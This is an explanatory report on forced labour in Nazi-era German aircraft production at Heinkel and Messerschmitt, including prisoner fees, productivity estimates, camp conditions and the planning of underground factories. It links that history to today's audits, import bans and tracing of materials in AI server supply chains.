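# Forced labour in German wartime aircraft production and its lessons for checking AI hardware supply chains

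## Forced labour, the checks meant to find it, and the parts of an AI server

Forced labour is work that a person does under threat and has not freely agreed to do. It became routine in German aircraft production during the Second World War. From 1941–42 on, fighter manufacturers hired concentration-camp prisoners for a daily fee from the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps, and by 1944 whole stages of production had moved into the camps. Forced labour is also found today in the supply chains for electronics, including the chips, servers and minerals used for artificial intelligence. Governments and companies try to detect and stop it with factory audits, import bans, tracing of materials and supplier reviews. Whether these measures work depends heavily on who can see the coercion and how they respond, and the German aircraft firms are a good case for studying both.

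### What counts as forced labour

The legal definition of forced labour comes from the 1930 Convention No. 29 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), now the United Nations' labour agency. It covers work or service "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" and for which that person "has not offered himself voluntarily". A case must therefore involve both a threat and a lack of consent.

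Each element is broader than it sounds. *Combating forced labour* (2025), a handbook by the ILO and the International Organisation of Employers (IOE), counts the threat of a penalty even if nobody carries it out, and the threat can be against a worker's family or colleagues instead of the worker. Workers must also give informed consent and remain free to withdraw it. A person who took a job because a recruiter lied about it has not consented, and neither has a person who took a job willingly but can no longer leave.

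Threats and lack of consent are hard to observe directly, so the ILO uses eleven indicators: abuse of vulnerability, deception, restriction of movement, isolation, physical and sexual violence, intimidation and threats, retention of identity documents, withholding of wages, debt bondage, abusive working and living conditions, and excessive overtime. A visitor can see signs of some of these, such as a locked gate. Others show up in records, such as unexplained deductions on a payslip. Deception and threats may leave no evidence except the worker's memory. The ILO sets no minimum number of indicators for a finding of forced labour. One is a reason to investigate further, and several together may amount to forced labour if they establish both threat and lack of consent. The European Union's new guidelines also set no minimum and call for a reasoned assessment of the evidence, according to the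 National Law Review.

The ILO and IOE cite a 2022 estimate that 27.6 million people were in forced labour, 3.3 million of them children. About 3.2 million of the 27.6 million worked in manufacturing.

Forced labour is state-imposed when a government compels the work. In June 2026, for example, an ILO committee criticised Turkmenistan's government for continuing to force public employees to work in the cotton harvest, according to Turkmen.news' *ILO Urges Turkmenistan to Eliminate Forced Labor* (2026). The farm or factory that receives such workers need not threaten anybody. The Mekong Club, an anti-slavery association for businesses, points out that the compulsion may come from laws, policies or official practice. An inspector who checks only the employer's behaviour can therefore miss it.

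Convention No. 29 lets a state make prisoners work only if a court has convicted them, a public authority controls the work, and they are not hired out to private companies. The SS held most camp prisoners without a court conviction and leased them to firms, so the practice failed two of these conditions. The convention also exempts work in emergencies, including war, but the ILO and IOE stress that such work must be limited to what the emergency strictly requires. It is hard to see how years of routine factory production would meet that limit.

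Debt bondage can happen without state involvement. Suppose a worker borrows half a year's pay to cover a recruiter's fee for a job abroad. The employer deducts instalments from each wage packet and also charges for food and a dormitory bed, so the debt barely shrinks. If the worker cannot quit until the debt is repaid, the work is forced even without a locked gate.

Child labour and forced labour overlap but are not the same. The Government of Canada's *Risk Assessment of Forced Labour in Procurement* records that children dig minerals for electronics in small-scale mines. Some are coerced, while others work beside their parents because the family is poor. Canada's import measures cover goods made with either forced or child labour, according to Anti-Slavery International's *Child labour and import bans* (2026), but the International Cocoa Initiative (2026) reads the EU ban as covering only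 child labour connected to slavery or similar practices.

Some jobs are bad without being forced labour. *Electrocutions, Intimidation and Wage Theft Haunt Europe's Data Center Workers* (McNamara and Daalder, 2026) describes an electrical tester on a Google data-centre site in Belgium who had worked almost ten hours when his manager asked for two more tests. His protective suit was locked in another room and people were waiting, so he went ahead without it. He was on a week-by-week contract and believed that refusing could cost him his job. He was doing dangerous work under pressure, which matches two or three of the indicators. But under the ILO's test, poor conditions amount to forced labour only if coercion and lack of consent are both present, and nothing in his story suggests that anyone would have stopped him from quitting. The distinction is not always clear, because the World Economic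 Forum's *Harnessing Data and Intelligence for Collective Advantage* (2026) counts a threat of dismissal among the possible penalties, and that threat can be very serious for a migrant whose visa or housing depends on the job.

### Four kinds of check

Factory audits are usually carried out by private firms paid by the buyer or the factory itself. The auditors read documents, walk through the site and interview workers, then compare what they find. Warning signs include a staff list that does not match the people on the floor and an unusually short accident log. The ILO and IOE consider interviews indispensable because only workers or their representatives can explain whether the workers are free to leave. Interviews are also the weak point of an audit, because workers who fear the consequences may not answer frankly. When auditors find a problem, they normally respond with a corrective action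 plan that sets deadlines. Audits have no legal force, so the factory's customers decide what happens if it ignores the plan. A critic writing for openDemocracy argues that audits and codes of conduct have done little to change how large buyers behave.

An import ban has legal force, and customs officers or market authorities can enforce it using evidence gathered outside the factory: petitions from advocacy groups, trade records, and reports by UN bodies or academics. For goods from Xinjiang, the Uyghur home region in western China, US law presumes forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise, the UN Global Compact explains. The EU's ban will apply from 14 December 2027, and Anti-Slavery International notes that it covers exports and goods already on sale as well as imports. Goods found to be made with forced labour are shut out of the market, and some firms have paid back wages and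 improved conditions to regain access to American buyers, openDemocracy reports. But workers can lose their jobs when orders stop, and US customs has no duty to consult them before it acts, as Freedom Collaborative's *Human rights advocates say import bans have long-term benefits for workers* notes alongside the advocates' case. Suppliers can also reroute their goods. A Uyghur Human Rights Project study, summarised in the China Global South Project's *Uyghur Forced Labor May Be Distributed Across Global South Supply Chains* (2026), concludes that enforcement is shifting the risk to other supply chains without eliminating it. More countries are nevertheless adopting bans. Walk Free (2026), an anti-slavery organisation, lists Indonesia, Pakistan and El Salvador among the newest.

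Traceability means following a material back through every owner and process to its origin. Companies do this themselves or pay software vendors and industry schemes to do it. The evidence is mostly paperwork: purchase orders, shipping records and certificates showing who held the material at each step. This evidence is weakest at the smelter or refiner, where ore from many mines goes into one furnace. A successful trace identifies a place and a list of companies, but someone still has to find out whether the people there work freely. If they do not, the buyer can press for changes or buy elsewhere. Sourcemap's *ILO Releases Updated Guidance on State-Imposed Forced Labour, Will Inform EUFLR Enforcement* (2026) argues that where a state imposes the labour, avoiding the region is often the only remedy a company has. Sourcemap sells mapping software and so has an interest in this conclusion,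 but the logic seems right, because a foreign customer cannot repeal a government programme.

Due diligence is the wider process that audits and tracing feed into. A company carries it out on itself and its suppliers, following principles that the United Nations adopted in 2011. The ILO and IOE break it into five steps: commit to a policy, identify the risks, act on them, track the results and report publicly. The evidence ranges from country risk profiles to workers' complaints. When harm is found, a company that caused or contributed to it should help put it right, while one linked to it only through a supplier should use whatever influence it has. Parts of this are now law in several countries. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston, 2025) reviews more than a dozen enacted and pending laws and concludes that only some of them apply to AI companies.

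KnowTheChain, a project that scores companies on how they address forced labour, examined 45 of the largest technology firms in 2025, and only three earned more than half marks (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Forced labour remains a huge risk in tech industry supply chains*, 2025). Two-thirds of the firms disclosed how they assess supply chain risks, but only one in five gave specific examples of consulting affected people or other outsiders while doing so (Computer Weekly, *Tech sector still failing to rid supply chains of forced labour*). The scores rate what companies disclose and do about forced labour, not how much of it their suppliers use.

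### Taking a server apart

A top-end AI server in 2026 is a cabinet the size of a large wardrobe. The newest from Nvidia, the American chip designer, is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that links 72 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, reports that one system has nearly two million components. According to NVIDIA (2026), more than 350 factories in 30 countries help produce it.

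Inside the rack, the parts sit in flat drawers called trays. The previous model, the GB300, has 18 trays of processors, nine trays of switches that connect them, and six or eight shelves of power supplies, according to Lenovo Press. The table gives the approximate tier of each part, counting from a cloud company that buys a finished rack.

| Part | Tier | Who makes it, and where | Main metals |
|---|---|---|---|
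| Finished rack | 1 | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and other Taiwanese firms | Steel, aluminium, copper |
| Processor | 2–3 | Nvidia (US) designs it; TSMC (Taiwan) makes the chip | Copper, some gold |
| Memory | 2–3 | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Copper, some gold |
| Circuit board | 2 | Mostly firms in Taiwan and China | Copper, gold |
| Power supply | 2 | Largely Taiwanese firms, with plants in China and Thailand | Copper, aluminium |
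| Heat sinks and cold plates | 2 | Taiwanese and Western firms | Copper, aluminium |
| Capacitors | 3 | Firms in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China | Tantalum, aluminium |
| Refined metal | 4 | Smelters and refiners, many of them in China | All of the above |
| Ore | 5 and beyond | Mines, including those of the Democratic Republic of Congo | All of the above |

A supplier's tier number depends on the buyer. TSMC is two or three steps away from a cloud company but sells directly to Nvidia, so it is tier 1 for Nvidia.

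Taiwan dominates the upper rows. NVIDIA says that parts for the rack come together there from 25 factory sites, and it names firms that make, package and test chips as well as the assemblers. According to TVBS News, a central circuit board now replaces most of the cables, tubing and fans, which cut the time to assemble a rack from two hours to five minutes. Some of that work has presumably moved into the board factories, one step further from the customer.

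Capacitors are small components that store charge and smooth the flow of current. Thousands of them sit on circuit boards and in power supplies. According to the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, a Vera Rubin rack has 24 power supplies, six to a shelf, each with its own capacitors. The power supplies convert mains electricity to the 50 volts that the trays use. The processors turn nearly all of that power into heat. Older servers remove the heat with finned metal heat sinks and fans, while the new racks pump liquid through cold plates, metal blocks that sit on the chips.

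By weight, the metals in a server are mostly ordinary. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) reports that a standard rack server, which is much smaller than an AI rack, contains about a kilogram of copper in its wiring, boards and heat sinks, and about 0.3 grams of tantalum in its capacitors. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) likewise attributes nearly all the metal depletion from making one Nvidia card, the A100, to its heat sink and circuit board. However, depletion is an environmental measure and a poor guide to labour conditions, and the tantalum may well be a greater labour concern than the copper.

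A finished product does not show where its metals were mined. *Dismantle and Dissolve, (Re)build, Remix* (2026) describes taking graphics cards apart by hand. This recovered the aluminium, iron and copper, including the copper layers of a circuit board once the resin had been dissolved, but extracting the tantalum from the capacitors would have required industrial equipment. A customs officer with hand tools would do no better, and would in any case learn nothing about the mine. Any check on the metals has to rely on records made earlier in the supply chain.

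The Canadian assessment finds documented forced labour in most countries that produce electronics and at most tiers of the supply chain. It draws on the monitoring group Electronics Watch, which worked with factory workers between 2016 and 2024. The finding covers computer and communications hardware in general, so it doesn't establish whether any particular AI server was made with forced labour.

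Some of the evidence relates more directly to the parts in the table. KnowTheChain points to recruitment fees and deceptive contracts among migrant workers in Taiwan, where most of the upper tiers are concentrated. These practices put workers at risk of debt bondage. At the other end of the chain, *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists Congolese cobalt and tantalum among the raw materials of AI hardware, and the Canadian assessment locates most of the child labour in small-scale mines.

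Xinjiang also supplies raw materials. According to the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region, a 2025 investigation by the legal group Global Rights Compliance found that producers of titanium, lithium, beryllium and magnesium there rely heavily on labour transfers, the state programmes that place Uyghurs in jobs. Radio Free Asia's *Critical mineral industries in China's far west using Uyghur forced labor* (2025) reports that the investigators identified 15 companies that had bought directly from the region in the previous two years and 68 customers further down the chain. The report highlights uses in paint, aircraft parts, thermos flasks and defence equipment. Electronics makers use beryllium in connectors and magnesium in light alloys, so metal from Xinjiang could plausibly end up in servers, but this evidence does not show that it does.

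No single party can see the whole supply chain. Companies hold audit reports and supplier lists, governments hold inspection and border records, and unions and charities hold workers' own accounts. The World Economic Forum's paper argues that this information is rarely combined.

### How far the wartime comparison goes

A German aircraft manufacturer in 1943 could see the forced labour it used. The prisoners worked on its own premises or in camp workshops that made its parts, and it paid the SS for them by the day. The WVHA, the SS office that ran the camps, decided which firms got prisoners. The Air Ministry ordered the aircraft, financed the plants and supervised production. The people in charge were one step away from the coercion, whereas a cloud company today may be six steps away from a miner. The wartime cases are therefore useful for studying what managers, auditors and officials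 do when they know about forced labour.

In wartime Germany, a state body hired out captive workers to firms short of labour, charging a fee that the firms could process through their ordinary accounts. Chinese labour transfers are similar in some ways, since officials supply workers to companies. Recruitment debt in Taiwan coerces workers through private brokers and loans, and this has no real counterpart in the German camps.

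This section does not compare the crimes. The SS starved, beat and murdered prisoners and worked great numbers of them to death, under a regime that was committing genocide. A migrant worker in debt to a broker suffers a serious but different wrong, and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang must be judged on its own evidence. Today's checks also have a different purpose. Customs officers and auditors are at least supposed to find and stop forced labour, whereas the German state in 1943 supplied the prisoners, bought the aircraft and did not want to end the practice.

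## Heinkel at Oranienburg: how an aircraft firm came to hire camp prisoners

Camp prisoners were the last large group of workers that German aircraft firms turned to. The labour shortage that led them to do so began before the war. Rearmament had brought full employment by 1934–35, and *Fordism and Unfree Labour* (Hachtmann, 2010) describes how firms were soon competing for skilled metalworkers. Heinkel, best known for its bombers, grew with rearmament. Its main works at Rostock, on the Baltic coast, employed about 9,000 people by 1939, according to *Technikgeschichte kontrovers* (Albrecht, Busjan and colleagues, 2007).

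The army then drafted German men out of the factories. Heinkel was better protected than most firms. The historian Lutz Budraß, writing in the same volume, says it could get exemptions from military service almost at will, and research institutes placed some of their best engineers there to save them from the draft. But exemptions only protected workers Heinkel already had or could hire, and aircraft production needed thousands more.

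German industry next turned to foreigners, taking in millions from 1939 on. Some of the first civilians had volunteered, but the authorities increasingly deported people to Germany to work. From 1941–42 firms also used Soviet prisoners of war and deported Soviet civilians, whom Nazi propaganda called subhuman. *Did Firms Profit from Concentration Camp Labour* (Spoerer 2020) describes how such ideological objections faded as the labour shortage grew. Eventually the only sizeable groups still available were married German women and camp prisoners. The regime feared that conscripting all women would harm the public mood, so camp prisoners were the remaining source of labour.

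Heinkel's timing doesn't quite fit this account, in which each step seems to force the next. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM) dates the critical phase of the labour shortage to the defeat at Stalingrad in the winter of 1942–43, but Heinkel was using prisoners more than a year before that. Spoerer also mentions a possible attempt by the firm to get prisoners in early 1940, which the authorities refused.

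### The works beside Sachsenhausen

Heinkel had built a second large works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, with a housing estate for employees. The SS had opened the Sachsenhausen concentration camp near the town in July 1936.

In the autumn of 1941 the SS began sending small groups of prisoners to the factory by day and taking them back to the camp every evening. Heinkel was the first German aircraft company to work with the SS, according to *Oranienburg-Heinkelwerke*, a history published by the '45 Aid Society, a British charity for Holocaust survivors. Between August and October 1941, about 12,000 Soviet prisoners of war arrived at Sachsenhausen, and the SS shot most of them soon afterwards, as USHMM's *Sachsenhausen key dates* records. The SS evidently didn't put production first at that point, since it was killing thousands of potential workers next to a factory that wanted more of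 them.

Spoerer dates Heinkel's negotiations for a larger contingent from December 1941 to August 1942, and concludes that the firm took the initiative and the authorities agreed. Hachtmann reports that the works was due to take prisoners from Sachsenhausen in early March 1942, but they were so weak that they had to go back after a single day. Management dropped the plan, then took prisoners that August. By then the managers had seen what the camp did to people, and their recorded objection was that these people couldn't work.

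Meanwhile, on 3 March 1942, the SS placed the camps under its economic office, the WVHA. In April the office's head, Oswald Pohl, wrote a report that already pointed to a shift from punishment towards labour, according to the introduction to German History in Documents and Images' *Bericht von Oswald Pohl an Heinrich Himmler über den Ausbau der Konzentrationslager*.

According to Hachtmann, Oranienburg began using camp prisoners in August 1942 and was the first plant to do so in regular industrial mass production. The prisoners lived in a new camp inside the factory grounds and built the He 177, a heavy bomber. In April 1943 the firm converted most of the plant to prisoner labour. Hachtmann counts almost 4,000 prisoners there in mid-1943 and 6,000 a year later. The '45 Aid Society gives almost 7,000 for June 1944, which made the camp Sachsenhausen's largest subcamp.

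Other firms followed Heinkel. In September 1942 Hitler decided that subcamps should be built near the arms factories, which was roughly what Heinkel already had. Himmler, the head of the SS, had wanted to move arms production into the camps, where the SS would control it. BMW's camp at Allach, near Munich, opened in early 1943 and held about 5,000 prisoners, according to Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte, Bavaria's public history institute. By autumn 1943 Junkers had 1,300 prisoners and Messerschmitt about 3,500. By early 1944 the aircraft industry had roughly 36,000.

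The clearest case of direct copying comes from within Heinkel. Air raids forced the Rostock works to disperse, and in November 1943 it opened a plant with a camp on an airbase at Barth, further along the coast. Otto Köhler, the former head of the Rostock works, told East German investigators in 1964 that the agreement for Barth followed the Oranienburg model. He also said that new orders had forced the firm into a sudden decision to use prisoners, and he named two colleagues as responsible. Jeske, who draws on the statement in *Das KZ-Außenlager Barth*, believes Köhler about the Oranienburg model but doubts the rest, since the new orders arrived only shortly before the plant opened.

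### What the firm paid for and what it got

Each Heinkel works was a separate economic unit and had to make its own application to the WVHA for prisoners, and its managers travelled to the camps to negotiate. Once the WVHA had approved a contingent, the firm could choose the prisoners. Jeske writes that Heinkel's representatives looked mainly at women's health and at men's trades and training.

The SS then transported and guarded the prisoners and provided their food, clothing and medical care. It is less clear who paid for housing. Hachtmann lists it among the tasks of the SS, but Jeske says the SS did not normally pay for it when a subcamp was set up. Spoerer found no uniform rule. Firms often paid in advance for barracks, extra food or the guarding of women, and could deduct part of the cost from the fee.

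Until the end of September 1942, firms paid a fee of two to four marks per prisoner per day, although Messerschmitt had paid up to ten for skilled men. From October they paid six marks for a skilled prisoner and four for an unskilled man or any woman. At those rates, the nearly 4,000 prisoners at Oranienburg in mid-1943 would have cost between 16,000 and 24,000 marks a day. According to Spoerer and Hachtmann, this money went to the Reich's treasury rather than the SS, so the state that bought the bombers also collected a fee for the prisoners who built them. Jeske instead names the Reich Security Main Office, another part of the SS, as the recipient.

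The prisoners received no wage. Some at Oranienburg got bonus certificates, a kind of camp money they could exchange for cigarettes or food in the canteen. At Barth the certificates bought only tinned vegetables, and prisoners with supervisory posts stole some of those.

Heinkel's managers judged the arrangement a complete success. According to Jeske, the main reason was that they had to manage only the work, while the SS dealt with everything else. They could count on a fixed number of people every day, which made it easier to match one stage of production to the next. They could also run the machines 21 hours a day, in shifts of ten and eleven hours. In its accounts, the works spread the fees over the wage bill for German skilled workers, so anyone who saw only the total would have taken it for an ordinary labour cost.

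### Why assembly lines mattered

Skilled metalworkers had once built aircraft by shaping and fitting parts largely on their own judgement, which a starving lawyer or farmhand could not do. By the time prisoners arrived, the industry had moved a long way from those methods. Engineers had broken complicated jobs into short, repetitive movements and installed machines that each performed a single operation. Work passed from one station to the next, and an untrained person could quickly learn the job at one station. Hachtmann calls this "war Fordism", after the American car maker Henry Ford, whose factories German managers studied closely.

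It also made that person easy to replace. Jeske found that planners at Barth assumed any prisoner could be exchanged for another. Training was so short that losing someone did the plant little harm. The method therefore removed one of the few practical reasons managers had to keep prisoners alive.

Managers also valued the assembly line as a means of control. In October 1943 William Werner, who oversaw aircraft-engine production across the industry, urged Hermann Göring, the air minister, to adopt full American-style assembly lines. He argued that too much engine assembly was still craft work, which gave workers room to take unauthorised breaks. On a continuous line, one absence stops everything and the supervisor sees at once who caused it. Hachtmann quotes Werner as saying that "with such a system" he could "really compel the foreigners to 100 per cent work".

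BMW's internal security staff grew by a third when prisoners came, and former prisoners have described having many chances for sabotage on an assembly line. Opel, which had Germany's most advanced car plants, decided against using camp prisoners because it feared they would make it less efficient. Historians disagree about the system as a whole. Karl Heinz Roth argues that slave labour could be profitable even in the most modern industry, while Wolfgang Sofsky sees the work as a means of terror to the end. Hachtmann thinks both overstate their case. In his view, prisoner labour served the firms reasonably well from 1942–43 on but would not have been viable in the long run, because it delayed automation.

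Oranienburg was only partly an assembly-line plant. Heinkel also used prisoners there as skilled workers, inspectors, draughtsmen and designers of production equipment. Assembly lines help to explain how the number of prisoners could grow into the thousands, but the firm also wanted skilled people it could no longer hire.

### Was it cheap?

Spoerer points out that the low fee of four to six marks a day doesn't show that prisoner labour was cheap, as many historians have assumed, unless it is compared with how much work a prisoner did. He therefore calculated, for March 1944, how productive a prisoner had to be for the firm to break even.

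The firm paid 4 marks for an 11-hour day from a semi-skilled prisoner in metalworking, or 0.364 marks an hour. A semi-skilled German metalworker cost 1.011 marks an hour, so hiring the prisoner saved money if he did more than 36% of the German's work in an hour. Spoerer puts the actual share at about 50%, give or take ten percentage points. At 50%, two prisoner-hours replaced one German hour and cost 0.73 marks, a saving of more than a quarter.

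| Prisoner's work | Fee per hour (marks) | German wage per hour (marks) | Break-even productivity | Estimated productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, metalworking | 0.545 | 1.210 | 45% | 40–60% |
| Semi-skilled, metalworking | 0.364 | 1.011 | 36% | 40–60% |
| Unskilled, metalworking | 0.364 | 0.795 | 46% | 30–50% |
| Women, metalworking | 0.364 | 0.582 | 63% | Above break-even |
| Carpenters, construction | 0.545 | 0.969 | 56% | 28–38% |
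| Masons, construction | 0.545 | 0.929 | 59% | 28–38% |
| Labourers, civil engineering | 0.364 | 0.684 | 53% | 28–38% |

The fee for an unskilled prisoner was the same, but the German he replaced earned less, so the firm broke even only if the prisoner produced 46% as much as the German. His output is estimated at only about 40%. At that rate the firm needed two and a half prisoner-hours to replace each German hour, and paid 0.91 marks instead of 0.795. The extra cost was much greater in construction, where firms themselves put a prisoner's output at a third of a German's. An hour's worth of a German labourer's work therefore cost about 1.09 marks instead of 0.684, some 60% more. The great majority of prisoners were unskilled or worked in construction. Spoerer concludes that, on average, prisoners were no cheaper than Germans or only slightly cheaper.

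The productivity column is the least reliable because it relies on scattered estimates. There is no general estimate for women, only the reasoning that they usually worked under less lethal conditions than men. The fee column is more reliable, but it leaves out the firms' spending on barracks and guards, as well as the social benefits they paid to Germans. Spoerer also thinks an 11-hour day is, if anything, too long. A ten-hour day would raise the semi-skilled break-even point to 40%, which is still below his central estimate.

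Some contemporaries rated prisoners' output more highly. *Building to Death* (2009), on Hamburg's arms industry, opens with an assessment that prisoners produced more than the same number of Germans because they worked longer hours and missed fewer days. Longer hours alone are unlikely to have achieved this. Germans in comparable industries averaged 50 hours a week in March 1944. Prisoners working six 11-hour days would have needed about 76% of German hourly productivity to match their output, well above Spoerer's range for men.

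Firms asked for prisoners, including unskilled ones, mostly because they could not find German workers like those in the table, and a wage freeze stopped them from bidding for the few there were. Without prisoners, a firm often had to leave machines idle and lucrative orders unfilled. Prisoners also could not quit, and managers could ignore safety rules when assigning them work. Towards the end of the war, Spoerer argues, firms cared less about money than about bringing their machines and skilled staff through the defeat, and prisoners could do the building work needed to move factories underground.

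He therefore thinks it is better to ask what firms expected. A company that sought prisoners when it could have done without them must have believed it would gain somehow, whatever its accounts showed later. He reviewed 33 documented decisions and places Heinkel among the firms in this group. He found no case in which a firm asked for prisoners to protect them.

### Life and death in the Heinkel camps

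Jeske reports that many Sachsenhausen prisoners regarded the Oranienburg works as a privileged camp for skilled workers, with better food and less brutal guards than the main camp. But they were comparing it with very bad conditions. A survivor quoted by Gedenkstättenforum, a German network of memorial sites, saw prisoners at the nearby SS brickworks carry sand in an endless circle to fill a swamp. Guards or overseers pushed some into the mud and held them under with poles. He believed that more than one man died there.

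Any privilege also depended on the prisoner being able to work. USHMM notes that, in the camp system generally, the SS killed prisoners who could no longer work, using gas chambers and other means.

From 1944 the Heinkel camp also took in prisoners whom the SS was moving away from the advancing Soviet army. The SS sorted them on arrival and shot many, according to the '45 Aid Society. Salek Benedikt, a teenager who had been in the Monowitz camp at Auschwitz, came by train. At night the train stopped and the guards made the prisoners take out the dead. So many died in the first week that everyone left in his wagon had room to sit down. Sachsenhausen was full, so the SS put his group in the Heinkel works. While they queued in an empty hangar to register, a man who knew his friend's father told Benedikt and the friend to say they were under sixteen. They did, though he gave no reason. The SS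 later sent Benedikt to the Flossenbürg camp.

The Society gives no death toll for the Heinkel camp. *1936-1945 Sachsenhausen concentration camp* reports that tens of thousands of people died in Sachsenhausen as a whole, from hunger, disease, forced labour, medical experiments, mistreatment and systematic killing.

Barth is better documented. More than 5,000 men and women passed through that camp, and Jeske estimates that over 500 died. Roughly equal numbers of men and women had arrived by January 1945, but 163 men had died, compared with nine women. Jeske attributes much of the difference to two SS men who beat and tortured the male prisoners daily, and some of it to overcrowding. Heinkel caused the overcrowding. The firm put the camp's capacity at 2,000, but about 3,000 people were living there by November 1944, and management then brought in more than 1,200 additional men.

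Jeske finds that Heinkel was pragmatic at Barth but showed prisoners little care, though some writers credit the firm with treating prisoners pragmatically and trying to keep the SS out of its workshops. She writes that a transfer from a main camp to a factory often improved a prisoner's chances, but how much depended on whether the plant's managers were willing to use their influence. Köhler later said that his management had asked the SS for better food, but no survivor's account suggests that any came. The factory had no business reason to press harder as long as it could order replacements for the sick and the dead.

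Most of Heinkel's files were lost in the war, according to *Firmenarchiv Heinkel*, the Deutsches Museum's catalogue of what remains. The surviving papers include the defence that Ernst Heinkel, the firm's founder, prepared for his denazification hearing, with a folder on the use of camp prisoners in his factories. According to the museum, the tribunal classed him as a "follower" of the regime in April 1948, and an appeal chamber exonerated him in January 1949.

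## Messerschmitt at Flossenbürg and Gusen: fighter production moved into the camps

Messerschmitt, which made Germany's main fighter, the Bf 109, moved factory work into existing concentration camps, whereas Heinkel had put a camp inside its factory. In January 1943 Messerschmitt's Regensburg company signed a contract with DEST, the SS-owned German Earth and Stone Works, to transfer part of its production to the Flossenbürg camp in north-eastern Bavaria. Perz (2023), in *KZ-Zwangsarbeit für eine rationelle Rüstungsproduktion im Luftkrieg*, draws on company files now held in Britain and finds that Messerschmitt took Heinkel's Oranienburg works as its model. Messerschmitt's plants had not yet been bombed, but the firm was already spreading out its production as a precaution and, like Heinkel, was short of workers.

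DEST was an odd choice of aircraft supplier, because the SS had founded it in 1938 to make bricks and cut granite for the regime's monumental buildings. *SS, Economy, Labor* describes the early brickworks as a commercial disaster, because the managers bought machines that needed skilled operators and staffed them with untrained prisoners. But DEST had sites inside the camps and prisoners to work in them, and Messerschmitt could provide the skills. The arrangement was also close to Himmler's original plan for arms production inside the camps.

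### From Regensburg to Gusen

On 13 August 1943 Allied bombers hit the largest firm building Messerschmitt fighters under licence, at Wiener Neustadt in Austria. Four days later they damaged the Regensburg works so badly that production stopped completely for some time. That autumn and winter Messerschmitt repeated the Flossenbürg arrangement in Austria, moving part of its Bf 109 production to Gusen, a branch of the Mauthausen camp near Linz.

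The SS had opened Gusen in 1940 beside granite quarries. Mauthausen Memorial's *The Gusen Branch Camp* records that thousands of prisoners died there between 1940 and 1942, some killed systematically and others from the conditions. When Messerschmitt and the gunmaker Steyr-Daimler-Puch moved in, deaths in the camp fell for a time, and conditions improved for the prisoners assigned to arms work, presumably because the SS valued trained riveters more than men carrying stone.

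According to *German Earth and Stone Works (DEST)*, a history on the website of Gusen's local memorial committee, DEST provided the site, the buildings and the prisoners, while the arms firms provided machinery, know-how and skilled workers. SS battalions guarded the prisoners and ran the camp. DEST was therefore a subcontractor, not just a supplier of labour. It delivered fuselages and wings, about 20 sets a day at Gusen, but could not have made them without its customer's machines and staff.

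Messerschmitt also sent managers. Friedrich Kessler, a production engineer and head of department at Regensburg, became technical director of the firm's operations at Gusen in November 1943. Perz dates the contract with DEST to less than six weeks before a meeting on 24 January 1944, so it was signed in mid-December at the earliest. The firm had apparently begun organising the work before signing it.

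By May 1944 Flossenbürg and Gusen accounted for about 35% of the Regensburg company's output. The share probably rose because the camp workshops were growing and because bombers badly damaged the main works again in February 1944. The Jerusalem Post's *Dark skies* gives the same 35%, from a June 1944 report to Himmler, as a share of all Messerschmitt production, but this seems to be a misreading because the group also had large works at Augsburg. Since the camps made parts and not finished aircraft, the percentage presumably measures their share of the work.

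### The search for tunnels

Scattering production over many small sites made it harder to bomb and harder to run. Each site had less of an assembly line, so the same output took more workers, and parts had to travel by rail and road, where aircraft could attack them. By the autumn of 1943 the Air Ministry regarded dispersal above ground as a stopgap. It set up a special staff for "cave construction" to look for underground space, but most of the caves, mines and tunnels it found were too small or too remote, or had the wrong climate for machinery.

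Messerschmitt's first candidate for an underground factory was a pair of road tunnels at Eschenlohe, in the Bavarian Alps, which the state had built to ease traffic to the 1936 Winter Olympics. The tunnels were 60 and 230 metres long, and converting them would have yielded about 6,000 square metres of floor. Göring ordered the conversion on 10 November 1943. This was little space for aircraft production, and the firm was soon looking for a site where it could dig a much larger factory.

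A purpose-built tunnel system appealed to Messerschmitt because it could hold a proper assembly line, which suited briefly trained prisoners. It would also protect the firm's machine tools, and the Reich would pay for it.

By then the SS was already using prisoners from Buchenwald to turn an old mine at Nordhausen, in central Germany, into a factory for the V-2 rocket. Hans Kammler, the head of SS construction, was in charge. *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor* (Neufeld, 2020) describes prisoners sleeping in the tunnels while the blasting went on day and night, with half-barrels for toilets. By the end of the winter 3,000 had died, and the SS had sent another 3,000 who were ill or dying to other camps, where they faced certain death. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, inspected the site and praised Kammler. According to Perz, Nordhausen became the standard for later projects.

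### Two meetings in January 1944

On 20 January 1944 Erhard Milch, the state secretary responsible for air armament, led a party from the Air Ministry to meet aircraft managers at the Lechfeld airfield near Augsburg. The party included the head of the cave staff and William Werner, who had pressed Göring to adopt assembly lines three months earlier. Roluf Lucht, director of Messerschmitt's Regensburg works, presented a plan to build an underground factory at St. Georgen, a village close to the Gusen camp.

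A stenographer recorded what Lucht and Milch said. Lucht told Milch that, according to the geologists, Germany had no better site. The ground was easy to dig and needed little lining, and the Danube and a railway were close by. He described the scheme as a project near Linz "using concentration-camp men" and said of the labour, "We'll do that ourselves with concentration-camp people." According to Perz, Milch needed little persuading and mainly wanted to know how soon production could start. Lucht promised 12,000 square metres within three months. Milch wanted the Eschenlohe tunnels for BMW's aircraft engines, so he approved the project on condition that Messerschmitt give them up.

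The following Monday, 24 January, fifteen men met at the Regensburg works to settle the details. Nine were senior Messerschmitt employees, and one came from the Air Ministry's cave staff. Another was Karl Fiebinger, a Viennese engineer who had already worked with the SS to plan tunnels for the rocket programme. The other four represented DEST. They included its managing director, Karl Mummenthey, who attended officially on Himmler's behalf, and Otto Walther, who ran its local works.

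The remaining two DEST men, Paul Wolfram and Johannes Grimm, managed the quarries and decided where prisoners worked. According to the memorial committee's history, Wolfram sent weak prisoners back to the camp to be killed, and also beat and killed prisoners himself. An American court sentenced Grimm to death in 1946. Messerschmitt's managers dealt with SS officials in Berlin, but they also planned the factory with the people who forced prisoners to work every day.

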